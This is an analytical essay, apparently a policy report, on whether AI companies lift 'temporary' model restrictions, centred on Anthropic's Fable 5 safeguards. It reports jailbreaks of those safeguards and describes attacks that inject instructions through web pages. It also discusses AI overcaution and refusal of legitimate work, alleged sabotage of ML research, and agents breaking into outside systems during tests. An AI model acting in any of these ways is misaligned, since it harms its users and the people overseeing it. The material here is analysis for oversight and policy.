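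Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. If these results are right, the breach gave an attacker no capability that other models didn't already provide.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and CNAS still considered the severity unresolved on 26 June. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a method that exposed simple weaknesses might expose more dangerous ones. That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but a weak reason to order every user cut off before anyone had settled the question.

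To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

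If weaker models could already do everything in the Amazon report, the new classifier prevented very little harm and wrongly blocked programmers' requests more often. Its main benefit was helping to get the model back.

### When harmless breaches count as failures

The Amazon finding counted as a jailbreak only because Fable 5's ban was so wide. Other public models found the same weaknesses without any bypass. Each harmless task a developer bans is another task that someone can get the model to do and report as a failure. The number of working jailbreaks can still fall, as it did in 0DIN's count, but a larger share of those that remain is likely to be harmless.

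News of a breach rarely makes its severity clear. The headline on a post by the security expert Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, could describe a trivial breach or a catastrophic one. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a summary of press coverage, Anthropic examined one early claim and found that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Having Opus 4.8 as a fallback model makes this confusion more likely, because a tester may mistake one of its answers for a breach of Fable 5.

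In July Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would rate 0 because every scanner can detect it.

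By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably rate 0 as well. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a scale, since its product has just been recalled, but CNAS, which doesn't sell a model, independently proposes asking how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. Without some such measure, a developer with a wide ban can face the same penalty for a harmless breach as for a serious one, and will be tempted to widen the ban again.

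Outsiders also need a way to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 because anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme covers only cybersecurity. Researchers who get past the biology block have no equally open channel, so the public is less likely to learn whether such breaches are minor.

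### Removing the knowledge itself

A model that never learned a subject can't reveal it, however cleverly a user asks. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this protection holds up when an attacker can retrain the model. They started with 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data had been filtered to remove text related to biological weapons, then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards.

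The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous material.

An attacker could afford the computation, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Good training material is harder to get. The researchers used an existing collection of relatively harmless documents that, together with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to produce. In the protein models described earlier, restoring the missing knowledge cost only about $80 in computing. The protection therefore depends heavily on how easily an attacker can find the missing data.

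Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone can't do, so the two methods work well together. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The researchers also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by training models on documents containing deliberately wrong biology. This added little protection and often made the filtered models better at the test questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

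Removing training data works better for facts than for behaviour, so it suits virology much better than harassment. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

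Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Opus 5 gives some reason for doubt, since it became much better in this area even though Anthropic avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks.

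Filtering might also work less well on larger models. Rathi and Radford call it "a blunt instrument", and warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from examples in a prompt. They recommend using it alongside other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so their results can't rule out this weakness in larger ones.

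For a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models' files to itself, leaving knowledge out of a model's training adds protection mainly if someone steals the files. A thief could run Fable 5 without its classifiers, but would have to rebuild any knowledge the model had never learned. The drawback is that the company couldn't restore that knowledge to legitimate users in a few weeks, as it did for many of them by retraining a classifier in August.

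### Whether robust refusal has side effects

Making refusal very hard to break might turn AI agents against their own users, according to *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a post on the forum LessWrong (simeon_c, November 2026). This is a hypothesis based on one incident, in which an AI system defied simeon_c's cofounder, and the post includes no measurements.

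According to simeon_c, nobody could resist months of expert manipulation without becoming paranoid, and training a model to resist it may have a similar effect. The model then behaves badly whenever its work comes near a forbidden subject, even when the user's request is legitimate. simeon_c suspects, less confidently, that outside filters cause the same problem, because an agent's run ends when a filter triggers.

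simeon_c would remove most cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, simeon_c accepts a ban on dangerous work but would enforce it outside the model, keeping the classifiers and dropping the refusals trained into the model.

An earlier set of incidents makes the hypothesis less convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so those safeguards can't have caused the break-ins. Claude had also been told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The cases don't disprove the hypothesis, because other safety training may have played a part. But they suggest that so many incidents involve cybersecurity simply because those are the tasks in which people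 ask agents to break into things.

Users have made similar complaints about AI research. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reported a developer's claim that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning work "at every stage". Anthropic blamed overcaution. A spokesperson said the company doesn't weaken answers about AI research when the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training.

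Another explanation, from Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), is that an agent which takes too much initiative can look like a saboteur. Breunig adds that a model's apology afterwards isn't evidence of what happened. He also thinks Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 in June destroyed much of the trust that would have made an innocent explanation believable. A limit built in during training makes the problem worse, because a user who gets poor code can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill, is being too cautious or has made an ordinary mistake.

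simeon_c proposes a test that outsiders could run. They would give an agent a series of tasks, from some close to cybersecurity to some clearly unrelated, and measure how often it acts against the user. If it misbehaved more near cybersecurity, that would fit the hypothesis, but it could also be because such tasks give an agent more opportunities to do damage. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the test on versions of the same model with weaker safety training, and for closed models only the developers can provide those.

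## Whether temporary bans are lifted, and what drives it

In June 2015 Google's new photo app labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised, removed the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes. In 2018 Wired found that the app returned nothing for searches such as "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". When The New York Times ran a similar test in 2023, the app still couldn't find a gorilla. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of restoring the label didn't outweigh the risk of harm.

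Image recognition improved greatly in those eight years, so weak technology can't explain the whole delay. The missing label hardly affects most users, while one repeat of the mistake would have caused a scandal. Google may have been right to leave the label off for good, but a temporary ban becomes permanent in practice if the company has no reason to lift it.

### How earlier blocks ended

| Block | Start and stated reason | Outcome | What users got instead |
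|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos: labels for apes and monkeys | June 2015, after the racist error | Left in place, at least until 2023 | Nothing |
| Bing Chat: five turns per conversation | February 2023; long chats confused the model | Relaxed in steps, to 30 turns by June 2023 | A higher limit |
| Gemini: images of people | February 2024; historically inaccurate pictures | Narrowed with better tools from August 2024, first for paying users | A new image model with smaller bans |
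| Gemini: election questions | Before the 2024 elections, as a precaution | Left in place, at least until March 2025 | A suggestion to use Google Search |
| OpenAI: images of named public figures | By 2023, to limit misuse | Relaxed by a change of policy in March 2025 | An opt-out for the people depicted |
| ChatGPT: mental health and adult content | Tightened in 2025 over users' mental health | Relaxation promised in October 2025; erotica still postponed in March 2026 | Age checks |
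| Character.AI: open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025; concerns from regulators, experts and parents | Tightened, with no planned end | Tools for making stories |
| Meta: AI characters for teenagers | January 2026, until a new version was ready | Tightened, with no date for a return | Meta's general assistant |

Microsoft loosened its limit fastest. Ten days after launch, it cut Bing Chat's conversations to five turns, each a question and its answer. Journalists had by then published long exchanges in which the chatbot turned hostile or declared its love. Four days after the cut, Microsoft allowed six turns. A numerical limit is easy to loosen because the company can raise it slightly, watch what happens and raise it again. A ban on a subject can't be eased that way unless the company divides the subject up, as Anthropic did when it exempted everyday biology questions in August.

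Google switched off all pictures of people in Gemini after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, hoped to restore them within a few weeks, but it took six months. After restoring them, Google still banned photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

Google cited elections as its reason for stopping Gemini from answering questions about them, but it kept the restriction after those elections had passed. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still refused political questions that rival chatbots answered.

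OpenAI mainly changed its mind about who should decide whether ChatGPT can generate images of public figures. It dropped its blanket limits and let public figures opt out instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. But in October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app, Sora, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected.

The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now safely relax most of those limits. He promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. OpenAI delayed the launch to early 2026, then postponed it again in March. Meanwhile, it tightened the rules for teenagers, and in January it began estimating users' ages and giving suspected minors a more limited ChatGPT.

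Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, banned minors from open-ended chat while families were suing it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. It did not present the ban as temporary, whereas Meta called its own ban a pause.

Companies were quickest to lift blocks on features that many people wanted and that the companies were eager to relaunch. The blocks that remained drove away few customers and protected the company from embarrassment. This pattern is plausible, but eight famous cases can't show how often companies lift temporary bans, because the press covers blocks that follow a scandal and rarely reports a small one that a company drops in a routine update.

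### Fable and the cheaper Claude models

After Fable 5's launch Anthropic changed its restrictions repeatedly, in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Tighter |
| July | Opus 5 may look for weaknesses in source code | Looser than Fable 5 |
| 7 August | Fable 5 answers more everyday biology questions | Looser |
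| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in source code | Looser |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 gets Fable's biology safeguards | Tighter |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 gets cybersecurity safeguards | Tighter |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1 | Looser |

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reported Anthropic's promise that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards would make 60% fewer mistaken blocks and that programmers using Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. The 85% figure is almost certainly the August improvement counted again, because Anthropic gave the same figure then and released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

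Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, but it is still not allowed to write code that exploits them, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for weaknesses. Anthropic reasons that people who have a program's source code are more often its defenders. This reasoning is less convincing for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

A better reason, based on Anthropic's own tests, is that letting Fable 5.1 search source code for weaknesses gave attackers little extra help, because the public could already do this with Opus 5. In one test, models without cybersecurity safeguards tried to find and exploit weaknesses in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, found a weakness in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another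 test, on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Letting Fable 5.1 write exploits would therefore have given attackers a great deal of extra help.

That reason is weaker for the next model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known weaknesses, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If Fable 5.2 keeps its predecessor's permission, attackers may be able to do things with it that they can't do with cheaper models.

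In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, cybersecurity must have made up about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). A Claude Code user who got the full 60% cut, on top of the earlier 60% cut from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, would see about a sixth as many cybersecurity interruptions as with Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

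The remaining mistakes can still reduce performance substantially. On a set of 66 long technical tasks, such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributed the gap to its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". The wording suggests that the safeguards it released may reduce performance less. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points.

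While Anthropic loosened Fable's limits, it extended similar ones to cheaper models. It judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical risk, so it applied the same biology safeguards to Opus 5.5. It also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on false positives. Sonnet 5.5, an even cheaper model, followed a week later. It was the first Sonnet to have cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026).

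Whether the ban is being lifted depends on whether one follows Fable or the newest Opus model. Fable blocks much less than it did in June, but a biologist who always uses the newest Opus had milder limits through the summer and then met Fable's in September. According to the notice Opus 5.5 showed such users, reproduced on bede.im, the model "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". Anthropic eased those limits in early November, according to SecureBio's tests. It had described each wider margin as a stage on the way to fewer blocks, but new models kept bringing new margins, and a company can keep every such promise this way while always having a temporary block in force.

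Google's filters may also have tightened that summer. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update to the Gemini app around 26 August made it refuse prompts for ordinary fiction, and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

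This is weak evidence. Google mentioned no change to the filters in its release notes, and nobody measured refusals before and after the update. The most detailed evidence in the article is a user's report of 26 tests, which is dated both 9 August and 9 September. If the earlier date is right, the report predates the late August update and can't describe its effects. SecureBio's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse more of the hazardous biology questions is stronger evidence, but it doesn't cover fiction.

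### Fewer mistakes or a lower standard

When a developer announces fewer mistaken blocks, critics of AI companies may suspect that it has weakened its safeguards. The drop alone doesn't show whether it has. Suppose a safeguard handles 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The invented figures below show three ways it could block 60% fewer harmless requests.

| Change | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught, by the old rules | Harmful requests caught, by the new rules |
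|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95 of 100 | Same rules |
| A better classifier | 400 | 95 of 100 | Same rules |
| The old classifier, set to block less | 400 | 80 of 100 | Same rules |
| Narrower rules | 400 | 76 of 100 | 76 of 80 |

Only the better classifier maintains the old standard. Setting the old classifier to block less lets through 15 more harmful requests, which would show up in the catch rate if the developer published it. Narrower rules are harder to detect. The developer no longer counts 20 of the 100 requests as harmful, and it catches 76 of the remaining 80, so its published catch rate is still 95%.

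Comparing the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change, on the same test requests labelled by the old rules, would therefore settle the question. A lower share after the change wouldn't necessarily mean the change was wrong, since blocking those 20 things protects nobody if any free model will do them. But in that case the developer should defend the change as a new policy, not as a more accurate filter.

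With Fable 5.1, Anthropic both allowed the search for weaknesses in source code and improved the classifier on work that had always been allowed, such as patching known flaws. The model's safety document comes close to giving the right two figures for cybersecurity, which are how much harmful work the classifiers catch and how much legitimate work they block. The new classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. They still blocked more of it than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the stronger model.

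That test has two limits. It uses Anthropic's current categories of harm, which no longer cover source code. And a perfect score says less than it seems to. If a classifier misses none of *n* harmful test requests, one can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about

3 ÷ n

With 300 test requests, the classifier could still be missing 1% of harmful requests. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Both figures assume that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers try to write requests unlike those in the test.

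According to paddo, testers at Trajectory Labs tried to break the safeguards by sending Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours. The model never wrote a working exploit on its own, but the testers got four with the help of a second, weaker model. This suggests that the classifier did not get much easier to fool as it became less disruptive, though one firm's attempt can't rule out that better methods would succeed.

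Anthropic has published the fall in blocks for biology, but not the share of hazardous questions its safeguards catch. It says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, and outsiders could check this if it published that share for both models. SecureBio's repeated tests of Opus 5.5 on both harmless and hazardous questions show that this can be measured.

Blocking less can also make some users safer. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page or file for someone's AI agent to read and obey. Fable 5.1 resists this well, but when its classifier triggers, the older Opus 4.8 usually takes over. In one of Anthropic's tests, automated attacks of this kind triggered the switch on 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself was compromised. As paddo acknowledges, these were deliberately hostile cybersecurity tasks,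 on which the classifier is supposed to trigger. The requests that triggered it may also have been harder to withstand. Still, a mistaken block gives the user a worse answer and can also pass a dangerous web page to a model that is easier to trick.

### What pushes companies each way

The clearest case of cause and effect involves government action. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, which blocked the jailbreak that had led to the US export controls. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier so that it flagged fewer harmless requests. Two months later, Fable 5.1 mistakenly blocked fewer requests, so the tightening turned out to be largely temporary.

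Public anger clearly changed one policy, the secrecy of Anthropic's limits on AI research. Anthropic agreed to give notice when a block occurred, but it did not end the blocks.

It is harder to tell what effect complaints had for biologists and programmers. Anthropic said at launch, before most users had tried the model, that it meant to reduce false positives, and it told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively. The complaints came next, then the improvements. The complaints may have sped up the improvements, but Anthropic would probably have made some of them anyway.

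Revenue also gives Anthropic a strong reason to remove blocks that annoy programmers. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with new privacy options for businesses and a 75% cut in the price of reusing text the model had already processed. Axios saw these changes as an effort to keep customers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a 20% lower price.

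Revenue is probably not the only consideration, however, because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stricter biology safeguards even though the model was likely to attract many users. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as performing like Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic said it tightened the safeguards because the model had become more capable, and this pressure towards stricter limits returns with every release.

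Programmers have gained more from the changes than professional biologists. By early September the verification programme for life scientists had admitted its first members, but it was open only to US organisations. Programmers probably bring in far more money than virologists, which would explain why they benefited first. Anthropic's view that a mistake in biology could be far worse than one in cybersecurity would explain it too, so the order of events doesn't show which reason mattered more. A better test would be a block on low-risk behaviour that affects few paying customers. Google Photos' block on labelling gorillas is a discouraging example, because it stayed in place for years.

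Competition may have influenced OpenAI's image rules. The Decoder pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 put almost no restrictions on images, and that US politics had turned against content moderation. Jang gave other reasons for the change. The Decoder's explanation is reasonable, but it rests on timing, and its article contains no evidence that anyone at OpenAI changed the rules because of Grok.

Incidents usually push companies to tighten restrictions, as they did at Character.AI and Google. But the July attack on Hugging Face showed that blocks can also do harm, because safeguards hindered the defenders. Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, lists incident response among the tasks that its classifier now interrupts less often. Given the timing, the attack may have prompted this change, but Anthropic doesn't cite it as the reason.

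### What would make "interim" believable

The simplest commitment a company can make is to set a date, but companies have a poor record of meeting the dates they set. Hassabis said a restriction would last a few weeks, and it lasted six months. Altman promised a change for December, and the month passed without it. The dates were still useful because everyone could see that the companies were late. Anthropic never set a date for opening virology on Fable, so nobody can say whether it is late.

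Letting a ban expire automatically would be reckless for a subject like virology, where the danger won't end on schedule. A review date would only require the company to publish a decision that day to keep, narrow or lift the block, with its reasons. Anthropic already publishes a long safety document with each major model, and it released new versions of Fable in June, September and November. It could review each block in those documents with little extra work.

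The company would also need a test for lifting the block. For a virology filter, it might promise to narrow the block once a new classifier catches at least 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and stops no more than 5% of a fixed set of harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much damage a missed request could do. Setting them would at least make "until our safeguards improve" testable. A developer could train its classifier to pass the test, so an outside body should hold the test requests and keep them secret. Such an arrangement is plausible, since Anthropic has already let a US government centre test its old and new cybersecurity safeguards.

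Anthropic came closest to publishing a test for lifting a ban when it tied Fable 5's block on finding software weaknesses to what other models could already do. It did not apply this rule to Fable 5's blocks on virology or penetration testing. In its statement about Opus 5.5, the company said the wider margin was meant to reduce false positives, but it gave no number at which the margin would narrow.

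Some blocks might never pass a test for being lifted, because no classifier can separate requests that have different purposes but the same wording. A published test would make this clear, and the company could then stop calling the block temporary and work on verifying users instead.

Of the companies in this record, Anthropic has come closest to publishing both error rates, though only for cybersecurity and only on its own test requests. None of the eight older blocks came with either rate. Microsoft gave a related figure when it limited Bing Chat, saying that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. From that, users could roughly estimate how many people a limit on very long chats would affect, but a five-turn limit affected many more.

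Companies offer appeals mostly for individual mistakes. OpenAI lets adults it has mistaken for minors prove their age, and Anthropic gives members of its cybersecurity programme a form for reporting wrong blocks. These processes can help the user and, if the company studies the reports, improve the filter. They don't let a virologist argue that the rule itself is too broad and get a reasoned answer. OpenAI's opt-out gives outsiders more power than these processes do, because public figures can have images of themselves blocked without having to justify the request. No company has given users a similar right to have a block reviewed.
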